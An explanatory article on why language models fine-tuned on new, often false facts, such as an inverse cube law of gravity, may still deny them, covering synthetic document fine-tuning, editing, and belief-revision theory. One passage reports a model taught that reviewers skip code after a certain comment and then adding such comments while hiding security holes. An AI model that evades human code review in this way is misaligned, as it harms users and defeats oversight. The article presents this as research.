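# Why a language model trained on a new fact may still deny it

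## What it means for a model to deny what it was taught

A large language model learns facts from the text it is trained on, and its developers can teach it new ones later through further training, called fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on a new fact will usually state it when asked directly, but sometimes calls it false when the question takes another form. This matters to developers who want to keep a model up to date, and to safety researchers who deliberately plant false facts in models, for instance to make a malicious model reveal itself. Both groups need the model to treat the fact as true in situations they did not train for.

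In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Newton's actual law is F = Gm₁m₂/r², so doubling the distance between two masses reduces the force to a quarter. The training documents replaced r² with r³, which would reduce it to an eighth, and credited the formula to Newton's *Principia* of 1687. The trained model used the cubic law when given physics problems. But when the researchers showed it a text that stated the cubic law and asked what was false in the text, it identified the cubic law.

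Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, had found the same thing six months earlier with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Haiku also used the cubic law to solve a physics problem. But when the researchers then described a world with the square law and a world with the cubic law and asked which was more likely to be true, Haiku chose the one with the square law.

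In these experiments, the new fact is the cubic law. The old belief, meaning the model's answer before the extra training, is the square law. A self-contradiction occurs when the same trained model asserts the new fact in one context and denies it in another. Most new facts do not lead to self-contradiction. Wang and colleagues could insert all but the most implausible claims. A new fact may be true or false, but experimenters tend to pick false ones that contradict the model's old beliefs because these test the method hardest.

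### How training changes a model

Software cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by large tables of numbers, called weights, and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. The last layer yields a probability for every possible next token. In pretraining, the training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, over an enormous body of text, and adjusts the weights to make that token more probable. This lowers the loss, L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t. Fine-tuning repeats the procedure on a much smaller set of chosen texts. One round of fine-tuning turns the pretrained model into a chat assistant, and experiments on new facts usually fine-tune such an assistant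 again.

Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a great deal of memory. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which uses less memory by freezing the existing weights and training a small correction alongside them. If W₀ is a frozen table with n rows and n columns, the adapted layer computes with W₀ + BA, where B has n rows but only r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives typical sizes of n = 4,096 and r = 8. W₀ then holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together hold 65,536. Slocum and colleagues used r = 64, but found that the model could learn a new fact even with r = 1, provided it went through the training documents ten times instead of once.

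LoRA training therefore leaves in place all the weights that produced the old belief, and the correction it adds has to outweigh them. That correction applies whatever the prompt, so a model that computes with the cube and then says it is wrong is using the same weights both times, and only the text it is given has changed.

Nobody can look up a single entry for gravity in such a model. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) points out that models often store more facts than they have neurons, the individual units within a layer, so one neuron must serve several facts, and a single fact may be spread over many neurons. Retrieving a fact can also involve several layers. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) searched for the layers a model needs to complete prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is"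 with "German". They replaced the activations for Merkel with those for Bill Gates at some layers and kept them at others. They treated a layer as unnecessary if it could process the Gates activations without changing the answer. Across 2,000 prompts per model, the remaining sets averaged about six layers in LLaMA 3.1 8B, which has 32, and about eight in Qwen3 8B, which has 36. For roughly four in five prompts, the search also found a second set of layers, larger and deeper in the model, that led to the same answer.

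It is unclear whether models use this second route in ordinary operation, and Hochman and colleagues allow that it may be a leftover of training. If models do use it, fine-tuning could change one route to an answer and leave another unchanged, so contradictory answers would not be surprising. This explanation remains a conjecture for the gravity model.

### Two ways of teaching a new fact

Slocum and colleagues taught the cubic law by synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which is further training on thousands of machine-written documents that treat the new fact as true. The procedure, adapted from Wang and colleagues, begins with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact holds. The description settles side issues that a bare claim would leave open, such as whether a year on Earth would still last as long if gravity weakened with the cube of the distance. Wang and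 colleagues then reduce the description to a list of key facts. For each key fact, a language model proposes types of document in which it might naturally appear, such as a textbook or a news article, then develops specific ideas for each type and writes several full documents for each idea. Finally, the model criticises its drafts and rewrites them to make them more consistent and realistic. Wang and colleagues at first reported a large gain from this revision. They later found a bug that had kept the world description from the model writing the first drafts, and once they fixed it, revision helped only modestly.

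The corpus for one fact usually holds 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens in all. Writing it with Claude 3.5 Haiku cost Slocum and colleagues about $80. Before training, they added a short fixed tag to the start of every document and mixed in 40,000 ordinary web texts. Both steps reduce the new fact's salience, or how readily a model brings it up, whether or not it treats it as true. Without them, a model taught a false history of a drug for the nerve disease ALS may start mentioning the drug to people who ask about careers in health policy. The model reads the tag, but the training program leaves it out of the loss, so the model learns to continue from the tag but not to write it. Talk about the new fact becomes tied to a marker that no user will type, while the fact stays available when a question calls for it.

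The evidence is against this trick as a general explanation for the self-contradictions, even though it is designed to make the model's behaviour depend on context. Slocum and colleagues compared versions with and without the tag and the web texts and found little difference in how firmly the models held the new facts.

Training then works as it does in pretraining. The model learns to predict the documents and web texts token by token, and only the LoRA weights change. The standard documents are not conversations, so when the model later applies the cubic law to a user's physics problem, it is using a fact learned from one kind of text in another.

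Slocum and colleagues describe direct weight editing as localised updates to a model's weights. It requires no documents, only a sentence with an old and a new ending, for example changing the best temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F. AlphaEdit, the method they tested, searches for a layer that holds the old association and records the activations there for the subject of the sentence and for both endings. It then computes a change Δ to one weight matrix in that layer so that the subject leads to the new ending. To protect the model's other knowledge, it allows only changes for which ΔK = 0, where the columns of K are activations collected from 20,000 samples of Wikipedia text. The edited matrix therefore gives the same output as before on those inputs. A complex fact, such as a new law of gravity, has to be entered as a long list of such sentences, and these edits often fail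 to change the model's answers to questions other than those they target.

### Four classes of new fact

How well training instills a new fact depends heavily on the fact's prior, the probability the model assigned to it before training. Slocum and colleagues sorted the 24 false facts in their main experiments into four classes that roughly reflect their priors.

| Class | Relation to what the model already learned | Example |
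|---|---|---|
| After-cutoff | An event later than the knowledge cutoff, the date after which the training data contain little or nothing; no earlier text contradicts it | Syria's Assad regime crushed the uprising of December 2024 |
| Before-cutoff | A conceivable recent event that contradicts reports in the training data but no basic knowledge | Kansas voters approved the removal of abortion protections from the state constitution in August 2022 |
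| Subtle | A technical claim that sounds plausible and conflicts with established knowledge on inspection | Roman concrete heals its own cracks by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious | A claim that conflicts with basic scientific or historical knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

Nine of the 24 facts are egregious, and each other class has five. The boundaries between classes are a matter of judgement. Baking cakes at 450°F counts as egregious, as does the claim that Western intelligence services made up the Berlin Wall, although many people would accept the oven temperature. Wang and colleagues had no subtle class and classed the discovery of a new dwarf planet in 2024 as egregious. The facts can be ranked more objectively by how much probability the model gave them before fine-tuning, which Slocum and colleagues also measured, using two-option questions in which one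 option contained the new fact.

Facts about events after the model's training cutoff need separate handling, because the model has no old belief to fall back on when it denies them. Slocum and colleagues made false facts of this kind by reversing newsworthy events. Such events tend to be surprising, and the model often found the reversed version more plausible than the truth even before it was trained on that version.

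### Three cases that look alike

A user who gets the old answer from a newly trained model cannot tell from the answer what went wrong. Training may have failed to store the new fact, or stored it so that only certain wordings bring it out. The model may also recall the new fact and then reject it.

A model that never learned a fact should fail to produce it even under the most favourable conditions. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, devised a test of this for facts in Wikipedia. They give a model the article up to the point where the answer would first appear, and have it continue the text or answer a question about it. If more than half of the gradable responses to either task are right, they count the fact as stored. The test is easy to adapt to fine-tuning. A researcher can show the model one of its own training documents up to just before the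 exponent and see whether it writes a cube. Testing the model before training is just as important, because otherwise a right answer afterwards does not show that the training taught it the fact. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) reports such a check on six models, using 1,000 questions from each of two collections of facts. The models got between 3.8% and 6.0% right, which is low enough to credit later success to the training.

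Models often know a fact only in some wordings, even without fine-tuning. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as known only if the model correctly answers four differently phrased questions, two in the direction of the source text and two in reverse. By their measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 25–33% without written reasoning. For example, a model may be able to say where the band Oasis played its first gig, but not which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Fine-tuning has the same weakness. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites earlier work in which training on "A is B" did not teach a model that B is A. Facts added by directly editing a model can depend even more on wording. In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) used an editing method called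 ROME to give Qwen3-32B new facts about office-holders and company headquarters. The edited model answered 90.3% of the original questions correctly, but only 37.7% of the rephrased ones. Fine-tuning the same model on answers to several paraphrases of each question raised both figures to 100%.

In this second case, errors should depend on the wording. Rephrasing or reversing the question should change whether the model gives the new fact, whether or not the question asks if the fact is true. If the model instead recalls the fact and rejects it, errors should depend on the task. The model should state the new fact across many phrasings of an ordinary question and deny it across many phrasings of a request to judge whether it is true.

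Showing the model the new fact helps distinguish a failure to recall it from a rejection of it. If the model has trouble recalling the fact, a reminder should help. Consistent with this, Calderon and colleagues found that reversed questions were harder than direct ones when the model had to produce the answer, but no harder when it could pick from a list. If the model rejects the fact, a reminder gives it an opportunity to do so. Slocum and colleagues saw similar results for open questions and plain two-option questions. However, adherence to egregious facts was low when the model was given full descriptions of two worlds, one where the fact was true and one where it was false, and had to reason about which was real.

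This comparison is imperfect because the description of the true world is itself evidence and may sway the model. Asking for criticism has a similar flaw, since it implies that the text contains something false. The inverse cube model must have learned the cubic law, because it used the law on physics problems. But its answers alone do not show whether it recalled the law as something it had learned when it marked the text as false, or whether the prompt failed to trigger the new training and the model fell back on its old belief. A reasoning trace, the text some models write while working towards an answer, can resolve this if the model brings up the new fact unprompted and then dismisses it. Slocum and colleagues show a trace with the opposite outcome, in which a version of Qwen3-32B taught to bake cakes at 450°F mentioned 350°F as the common advice, weighed the two temperatures, and settled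 on 450°F.

### What "belief" means here

Wang and colleagues say loosely that a model "believes" a fact if it acts in line with that fact across many different situations. They add that it is uncertain whether language models have beliefs in any meaningful sense. Slocum and colleagues measure "belief depth", which covers how far a model uses the new fact in related tasks, whether the model maintains it when challenged, and whether the model's activations represent it like ordinary knowledge. Belief in this sense is a pattern of behaviour and internal representation. It comes in degrees, can be present in one setting and absent in another, and implies nothing about whether the model experiences anything.

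The definition needs each part because the others can mislead. A model told to pretend that a claim is true will repeat it in answer to most questions, so repetition is weak evidence. Activations are inconclusive too. Slocum and colleagues warn that a new fact may look different inside the model merely because the synthetic documents use unusual vocabulary, not because the model treats the fact as false.

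A model can act on a claim that it calls false when asked, as an experiment by Wang and colleagues shows. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku the false fact that human reviewers always skip code that follows a comment telling them to ignore it. When asked to compare the true and false accounts, the model almost never chose the false one. Yet when instructed to hide security holes in users' code, it sometimes added such comments. This is weaker evidence about SDF than it might seem, because stating the false fact in the instructions was enough to produce the same behaviour. Still, the result suggests that asking whether a model believes a claim is too coarse unless one also specifies the context and the measure.

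## What theory predicts when new training meets an old belief

A short calculation shows how a model can assert a new fact in one context and deny it in another, even though its training worked. The numbers are invented, but a real theory would have to explain the quantities they represent.

### An illustration in log-odds

If a claim has probability p, its log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)). Log-odds of 0 correspond to 50%, +3 to about 95%, and −3 to about 5%. Suppose a model has only two answers to choose from, the new fact and the old belief. Let the log-odds of the new fact in a context c be

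ℓ(c) = ℓ₀ + s(c) × Δ

where ℓ₀ is the prior, Δ is the full shift from training, and s(c) is the share of that shift that carries over to the context. Take a shift of 9. A direct question receives all of it, while a request to criticise a text receives 40%, or 3.6.

| Prior | Direct question | Request for criticism | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (12%) | +7 (99.9%) | +1.6 (83%) | The model accepts the new fact both times |
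| −6 (0.2%) | +3 (95%) | −2.4 (8%) | The model contradicts itself |
| −10 (0.005%) | −1 (27%) | −6.4 (0.2%) | The model keeps its old belief both times |

With a prior of −6, the model gives the new fact a probability of 95% when asked directly and 8% when asked for criticism. With a prior of −2, the request for criticism weakens the effect of the training just as much, but the two answers don't contradict each other because the model still gives the new fact a probability above 50%.

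For this shift and these shares, the model contradicts itself only if the fact's prior is between −9 and −3.6. That would explain why plausible facts seldom lead to contradictions, and it fits what Slocum and colleagues found, that facts with higher priors are easier to instil. Plausible facts can still produce contradictions if the share is small enough. For example, if an editing method carries only 10% of its shift over to a rephrased question, a fact with a prior of −2 ends up at −1.1, a probability of 25%.

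The formula's weak point is the share, s(c), because anyone can choose a value after the fact to match whatever a model did. The formula predicts something only if researchers estimate the share from some facts and then apply it to others. It also assumes that the prior is the same in every context, although a request for criticism may lower the prior because it implies there is an error. The formula allows only two answers, but a real model can also hedge or propose a third law of gravity. When a model reasons in writing, each sentence becomes part of the context for the next, so the odds can change before it reaches an answer.

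Simple addition may be wrong too. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a formula that Bigelow and colleagues fitted in earlier work on steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's activations. In that formula, steering adds a constant to the log-odds, but evidence in the prompt has diminishing returns. If fine-tuning has diminishing returns too, doubling the number of documents would less than double the shift.

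### Why training may carry over only in part

One reading of s(c) comes from the mathematics of gradient descent. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) analyses a minimal network that stores each fact as a link from a key to a value. The key is a vector representing the subject and the question, and the value is the answer. A training step on key k_b changes the first layer's output for another key k_a in proportion to their dot product, k_b · k_a, so the more alike two keys are, the more of the change they share. The paper applies this result to facts about different subjects. Applying it to two questions about the same fact is an extrapolation, but s(c) would then measure how similar the model's activations on a prompt are to its activations on the training documents.

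Training text affects how well a model can apply a new fact. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught Qwen3 models invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They then asked questions that depended on those facts, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Strict grading required the right conclusion, while lenient grading also accepted an answer that only stated the fact. When training repeated the fact in two fixed formats, lenient scores were 26–28 percentage points above strict ones, because the models often recited the fact without reaching the right conclusion. With 24 varied examples, the gap shrank to 3–4 points.

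Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, explain the difference between contexts in another way. They argue that a model implicitly infers from the prompt which task it faces, and that fine-tuning mainly changes that inference. *TuCo* (2025) describes the result as a trade-off in which the model improves on the tasks in its fine-tuning data but gets worse at others from pretraining, such as learning from examples in the prompt. The old ability remains, and Palit and colleagues, citing this work, note that a different prompt can restore it.

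The idea can be written as a weighted average:

P(answer | prompt) = Σₜ P(task t | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, task t)

Suppose the gravity model distinguishes two tasks: answering like its new documents and checking claims against textbook physics. It gives the cubic law a probability of 99% in the document task and its prior of 0.2% in the textbook task. If a direct question makes the document task 96% likely, the law's overall probability is 95%. If a request for criticism makes the document task only 8% likely, the overall probability is 8%. These figures match the log-odds results, so testing one fact in two contexts cannot show which of the two explanations is right.

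The two formulas give different results for a more plausible fact. With a prior of 12% and the same task probabilities, the weighted average gives 19% under criticism, whereas the log-odds formula gave 83%. Contradictions concentrate on implausible facts, which counts against task inference as the whole explanation. If fine-tuning changed only the inferred task, a request for criticism should bring back the old belief for plausible and implausible facts alike. A defender of task inference could reply that an implausible claim makes the model more likely to infer that the user wants errors found, but the explanation would then need the prior as well as the task.

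Palit and colleagues show how training could hide old knowledge without erasing it. In their minimal network, all keys share a component, so when the answers to the new facts cluster in one part of the vocabulary, training pushes the internal states of all old facts towards that cluster. Answers in the cluster then outrank the old answers, although the differences between the old facts stay largely intact. A slower change, specific to each fact, does lasting damage. In a pretrained model, OLMo 2 1B, removing a single direction from each weight update restored most of the lost answers. However, the old facts in this work did not contradict the new ones. Documents about a cubic law directly contradict the square law, so training on them may do more lasting damage to the old belief.

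### Shared computation

A model that reuses one computation for many inputs may have trouble changing its response to just one of them. Park and Choi (2026), in *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models*, call a component reused in this way a lifted state. In their simplified formulation, a state has a filter z and a value φ. An input with internal representation q activates the state to the degree a = σ(z · q), where σ is an increasing function. The state contributes aφ to the computation, so inputs that activate it equally receive the same contribution.

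This sharing lets a model apply what it learned from some cases to new ones, but it also makes the cases harder to revise separately. Suppose two inputs activate the state to degrees that differ by at most ε₁ before an update and ε₂ after it. Park and Choi prove that the changes the two inputs receive through the state can differ by at most ε₁‖φ₁‖ + ε₂‖φ₂‖, where φ₁ and φ₂ are the state's old and new values. To change one answer and preserve the other, the model has to separate the inputs, create a new state for one of them, or compensate elsewhere.

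Park and Choi tested the idea on whole numbers up to 1,000. They first trained models to label multiples of 2 and 5 positive and multiples of 3 negative, leaving out all multiples of 4 and all numbers that belonged to more than one group. The models generally extended the positive label to multiples of 4. Park and Choi then labelled multiples of 4 negative while still showing examples of the earlier rules. Most models learned the exception, but their accuracy also fell on the other even numbers, which should have stayed positive. It fell less on multiples of 5. The pattern appeared with full fine-tuning, with LoRA, and when the models saw the examples only in the prompt.

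Gravity may pose a similar problem, since the intensity of light and the force between electric charges also follow inverse square laws. If a model uses one computation for all of them, it must either separate gravity from the rest or change the others to inverse cube laws too. Ordinary web text in the training mix would favour separation. If the separation were only partial, the model might use the new computation for some gravity questions and the old one for others, but Park and Choi did not test whether their models contradicted themselves. In their experiment, a revision spread too far, whereas a model that denies its new fact has not spread the revision far enough. They also did not look inside the models. The errors may have arisen because even numbers resemble one another as text, so the results do not establish that a shared internal state caused them.

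### The classical theory of belief revision

Mechanisms can explain why a model gives two answers, but whether it should have changed its belief at all is a question about rationality. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the dominant formal theory in 1985, now known by their initials as AGM. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a set K of sentences that includes everything following logically from them. Expansion, K + p, adds a sentence p and its consequences. Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p along with enough other sentences that the rest no longer imply it. Revision combines the two:

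K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

The agent first gives up whatever implies that p is false, then adds p. The basic rules for revision include Success, which requires the result to contain p, and Consistency, which requires the result to contain no contradiction unless p is itself contradictory.

Logic alone does not settle which beliefs to give up. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by entrenchment, or how useful they are in inquiry and deliberation, and giving up the least entrenched first. Laws of nature should generally be kept over single observations because they explain more. Under this theory, replacing a model's belief in the law of gravity would therefore be one of the hardest revisions to make.

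Fine-tuning has no separate step that corresponds to contraction, and the correction that LoRA adds looks more like expansion. In AGM, an agent that added a sentence contradicting K would believe everything, because every sentence follows from a contradiction. A variant of the theory avoids this by using a belief base, a set of sentences that need not include all their consequences. In external revision, the agent adds p to the base first and removes ¬p afterwards. A model that contradicts itself resembles an agent that has added p but is stuck before removing ¬p. The analogy is loose, since fine-tuning also makes the old answer less probable wherever the documents are relevant to it.

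Success, the rule that an agent must accept any new claim, is the most controversial of the basic rules for revision, because an agent may reasonably find some claims too implausible. Several later theories drop it. In semi-revision, the agent accepts a conflicting claim only if it has more epistemic value than the beliefs it contradicts. In Makinson's screened revision, the agent keeps a protected core of beliefs and rejects anything inconsistent with them. A model that kept the square law for every question could satisfy either theory, but neither allows an agent to accept a claim for one question and reject it for another.

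### Problems with applying the theory to language models

Researchers have often treated editing a model's knowledge as belief revision. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber et al., 2024) identifies twelve problems with this approach, some of which belong to belief revision itself. To judge whether a model drew the right conclusions from a new fact, one must know the model's background beliefs and what the fact implies. For example, if Obama and Trudeau turned out to be compatriots, both might be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. If the new claim is that the moon is made of cheese, the consequences are even harder to list. Such drastic changes would test an editing method most severely, but they also have the least clear standard of success.

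Language models learn from text by many authors, and some researchers regard them as simulators of those authors with no single set of beliefs. If so, an edit might change one simulated author but not another, which would explain why it takes effect only in some contexts. Later training for truthful and consistent answers pushes models towards beliefs of their own, but Hase and colleagues say the extent is unknown. When an edit fails to spread, the cause may be the editing method, the model's limited ability to stay consistent, or its tendency to imitate its training data.

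It is also unclear whether pretraining teaches a model how to revise beliefs. Pretraining rewards predicting text from a fixed collection, and a few more steps of prediction need not trigger any process for reconsidering what the model already learned. Hase and colleagues cite one study that suggests otherwise, in which models sometimes relied more on sources that had proved informative during fine-tuning. Confidence poses a further difficulty because a model can express 80% confidence either through the probability of its answer or by writing that it is 80% sure, and changing one need not change the other.

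Hase and colleagues also built a setting in which they could calculate the correct revision. They generated 204 million tokens about a simplified world in which some facts made others more likely. For example, where a person studied affected their likely occupation. They trained a small language model on this text and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. They then taught the language model new facts by LoRA fine-tuning at rank 1 and compared its answers with the Bayesian model's. The language model learned the edited facts with 100% accuracy, but it correctly answered only 1% of the related questions whose answers should also have changed.

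One result comes close to denial. After an edit about where a person had studied, the model gave a high probability to the new university but not to the sentence stating that the claim "is true". Across all edits, the measured inconsistency between claims and statements about their truth rose from 0.40 to 0.52. The model had only 83 million parameters and was already inconsistent before editing. Hase and colleagues also think it had not learned what words such as "and" and "not" mean, so the result may not carry over to larger models.

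### Can denial be rational?

Denying a new fact may be rational when a model has seen far more evidence for the old one. A model has read a great many texts that support the inverse square law of gravity, either directly or through descriptions of orbits, tides and spacecraft. A rational agent with that evidence should conclude that a few sentences asserting an inverse cube law are wrong.

SDF supplies 40,000 documents, but their number matters less than their independence. Suppose a source is 19 times as likely to assert the cubic law if it is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, that assertion adds ln 19, or about 2.9, to the log-odds. From a prior of −6, one such source raises the probability to about 4.5%, and three independent ones raise it to 94%. If all 40,000 documents repeat one source, the probability stays at 4.5%. An ideal reader who knew that the documents all derive from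 one description would learn little about gravity from them, but one who took them for independent textbooks and news articles should be persuaded. Training does not reveal the documents' origin, and the prediction objective includes nothing that makes the model discount related documents.

A developer who updates a model after an election, or plants a false fact for a safety test, wants the new fact to prevail whatever the model learned before, so the training may not be meant as evidence at all. Hase and colleagues accept this aim when the new belief is universally trusted, however strongly it conflicts with existing ones. In their experiment, the Bayesian model counted each edit as 1,000 observations, or as the smallest number that would bring the new fact's probability to at least 95%. By that standard, keeping the old answer is an error. Ordinary fine-tuning specifies no such weight,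 and most editing datasets do not identify who wants the change. The source matters because Hase and colleagues also see reasons for models to doubt false claims from users, and perhaps to resist fine-tuning meant to remove safety guardrails.

The argument from evidence can therefore justify a model that rejects the cubic law everywhere, though a developer who wanted the model to accept the law would still count that as a failure. The argument is a weak defense of a model that uses the law to solve a physics problem and then calls it false, since the evidence from training is the same in both cases. Such a contradiction would be defensible only if the two prompts were different questions, such as what a particular author thinks and what is true.

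### The content and weight of a belief

Two models may give the same probability to a new fact and still differ in how easily new evidence changes that probability. Li and colleagues call the current prediction the content of a belief. The belief's weight is the number of new observations the prediction counts for. A person who has seen one head in two coin tosses and a person who has seen twenty in forty should both expect heads with probability 50%, but one more toss should change the first person's estimate much more. If a person initially considers every possible bias of the coin equally likely and then sees k heads in n tosses, the predicted probability of heads is (k + 1)/(n + 2), and the belief's weight is n.

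Li and colleagues measured both properties in nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They conveyed a coin's bias by several routes, such as a list of tosses, a summary of the counts or a stated probability, and then added the same new tosses. For each kind of question, they fitted

new prediction = c + aπ + Sκ

where π is the proportion of heads conveyed at first and κ the proportion in the m new tosses. The coefficient a shows how much of the old belief remains, and S how strongly the new evidence counts. The weight is then m × a/S. For an ideal observer, 64 tosses have a weight of 64 whether they arrive as a list or a summary. In the models, they were worth 20 to 53 tosses as a list and 9 to 151 as a summary. Larger models came no closer to 64.

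The weight a model gave to old evidence also depended on the question. In one case, no amount of new evidence moved the model from a stated probability when it estimated the number of heads in the next hundred tosses. When it gave the probability of heads on the next toss, the same statement was worth only 54 observations. When three of the models reasoned in writing, they wrote out the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. The 64 tosses were then worth 58 to 67 in either form. Li and colleagues conclude that the models keep no count of the evidence behind an answer and recover its weight by rereading the text in their context.

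In their steering experiments, a belief was sometimes easier to overturn when no text supported it. They changed the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B so that the models predicted as though they had seen a different list of tosses. Sixteen new tosses removed most of this change, whereas a neutral passage of the same length left it in place. A belief from an actual list survived the same sixteen tosses better. But in Qwen3.8-27B, which has a different architecture, the steered belief lasted about as well as one from an actual list.

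Li and colleagues did not test fine-tuning. A fact learned that way also has no supporting text in the prompt, so it might have little weight even when the model states it with high probability. But the lack of text in the prompt cannot by itself make a belief weak, because a model's belief in the inverse square law came from training too and can survive thousands of documents asserting the opposite. Li and colleagues propose fine-tuning one model on examples that resemble evidence and another on the target probability itself until both make the same prediction, then testing whether contrary evidence changes their predictions at the same rate.

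## Behavioural tests of models trained on documents

If a model denies a new fact because training has only partly overcome an old belief, denials should become more common as facts become less plausible. Wang and colleagues found this pattern in April 2025. They trained models on twelve false facts: four about events after the knowledge cutoff, four about events before it, and four egregious ones. One of the after-cutoff facts was that the singer Liam Payne survived an allergic reaction in October 2024. He actually died that month in a fall from a balcony. One of the egregious facts was that the results of arithmetic vary from place to place.

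Wang and colleagues questioned the models in four ways. A four-option question covered details of the new fact, and a two-option question asked the model to choose between the new fact and the old belief. An open question let the model answer in its own words, and another language model then judged which belief the answer fitted. In a side-by-side comparison, the model read full descriptions of a world where the new fact held and of the real world, and reasoned about which was more likely to be true. Only the comparison gave the model both a hint that something might be false and a chance to reason about it in writing. They expect both conditions to occur in real use, for example when a model on a long task comes across information that points to the truth.

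Training raised agreement with the new fact on the first three kinds of question in every class. In the comparison, agreement fell with each less plausible class of facts. Wang and colleagues concluded that SDF can insert all but the most implausible facts. They tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and R1 Distill 70B, a Llama model that learned to reason from the output of DeepSeek-R1.

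Training could also cause contradictions by damaging a model's general abilities. This is unlikely for Haiku and Llama, whose scores on standard tests of reasoning, knowledge and safety barely changed. GPT-4o-mini's scores fell much more, probably because OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts only conversations, so the researchers had to present each document as a chatbot's reply.

LoRA may contribute to the problem, since it leaves the original weights in place. When Wang and colleagues instead trained all of Llama's weights on the egregious facts, the model did at least as well on every test and better on some. This is consistent with the frozen weights preserving the old belief, but full training also adjusts far more parameters and may learn the documents better for that reason.

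The wording of the prompt affected a model's agreement even when its weights stayed the same. In the comparison, the model agreed slightly less when told that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles, and more when told that it had just learned something true and should answer accordingly.

### A larger set of tests

Slocum and colleagues doubled the number of facts to 24, added the subtle class, and put the trained models under more pressure. They used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct for most of the work and taught it one fact at a time. They compared each trained model with the original Llama, a version whose weights they had edited directly, and a version given the fact only in its system prompt (the instructions a developer places before a conversation).

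The prompted model has the original model's weights, so it shows how a model behaves when it goes along with a claim it has not learned. To make the comparison demanding, Slocum and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 system prompts that were as convincing as possible, then kept the one that produced the most agreement when compared side by side. Pasting the description of the false world into the system prompt worked less well.

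Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, compared each answer with descriptions of both worlds and classified it as fitting one of them or as ambiguous. Agreement is the share of unambiguous answers that favour the new fact, so a model that gave ambiguous answers to half the questions could still score 100%.

### Using the new fact without being reminded of it

On open questions, trained models usually gave the new fact if it was after-cutoff, before-cutoff or subtle. They gave egregious facts less reliably, but some of these did well. For example, the claim that reviewers skip code below a certain comment reached 80%. Wang and colleagues had found that Haiku almost never chose this claim in a side-by-side comparison. The two results come from different models, but they suggest that two measures of the same fact can differ widely.

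Slocum and colleagues also gave the models three kinds of task in which the new fact was relevant but the prompt did not state it. To test the false baking temperature, they asked for practical work, such as code for a smart oven. They also asked about consequences, such as the safety rules a commercial bakery needs for hot equipment, and for rough estimates, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out.

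In the practical tasks, trained models used the new fact at high rates in every class except the egregious one. Some facts also affected distant questions. A model that had learned the inverse cube law changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Another had learned a subtle falsehood, that traders unconsciously place orders at prices related by Fibonacci ratios. When asked whether a master's course in finance should require more psychology, with no mention of Fibonacci, it answered yes and cited research by Elena Marconi, who exists only in the training material.

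Scores for consequences and for estimates are hard to compare because the judge treated omissions differently in each. In questions about consequences, an answer that left out the new fact usually counted in favour of the old belief. In estimates, an answer that mentioned neither temperature counted as ambiguous and was left out of the score. A high score on estimates therefore shows that most of the unambiguous answers favoured the new fact, but not how many answers were unambiguous.

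The prompted model also used the new facts widely in all these tasks. Applying a fact to distant problems therefore shows that a model can reason from it, but not that the model has given up its old belief.

Slocum and colleagues ran two further checks on whether training only teaches a model to respond to familiar wording. They translated the open questions into Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, and agreement with the taught facts stayed the same, although all the training documents were in English. They also surrounded questions with up to ten distracting clauses, a common way to bypass behaviour that a model has learned only shallowly, and this did not reduce agreement either. Dependence on wording is therefore a poor explanation for denials of facts taught by SDF, although it remains a common problem with weaker methods.

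### Telling the model that its training was false

Slocum and colleagues then put "You were just finetuned on something false" in the system prompt and told the model to answer according to what it actually believed, using common sense and first principles. The trained models' agreement fell only slightly from its level on ordinary open questions, while the prompted model's fell substantially.

One model had been trained on the false claim that Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion protections in 2022. Under this instruction, it still answered that the amendment had passed, by 52% to 48%. The prompted model changed its answer to say that voters had rejected the amendment, and it gave the amendment's real name, "Value Them Both", instead of the invented one in the system prompt.

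However, the Kansas example is a weak test of the trained model. Nobody can work out the result of a referendum by reasoning alone, and the instruction did not say which belief was false. A model whose memory of the vote had changed had no other information to use. The instruction is a fairer test when the claim is about physics or arithmetic, because a model can check such a claim against other things it knows.

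Slocum and colleagues compared a general request for the model to scrutinise its knowledge with a warning that its recent answers had supported a false belief, and with a statement that it had been trained on something false. Agreement declined slightly as the warnings became more specific. Putting the request in the user's message worked slightly better than putting it in the system prompt, mainly on the prompted model.

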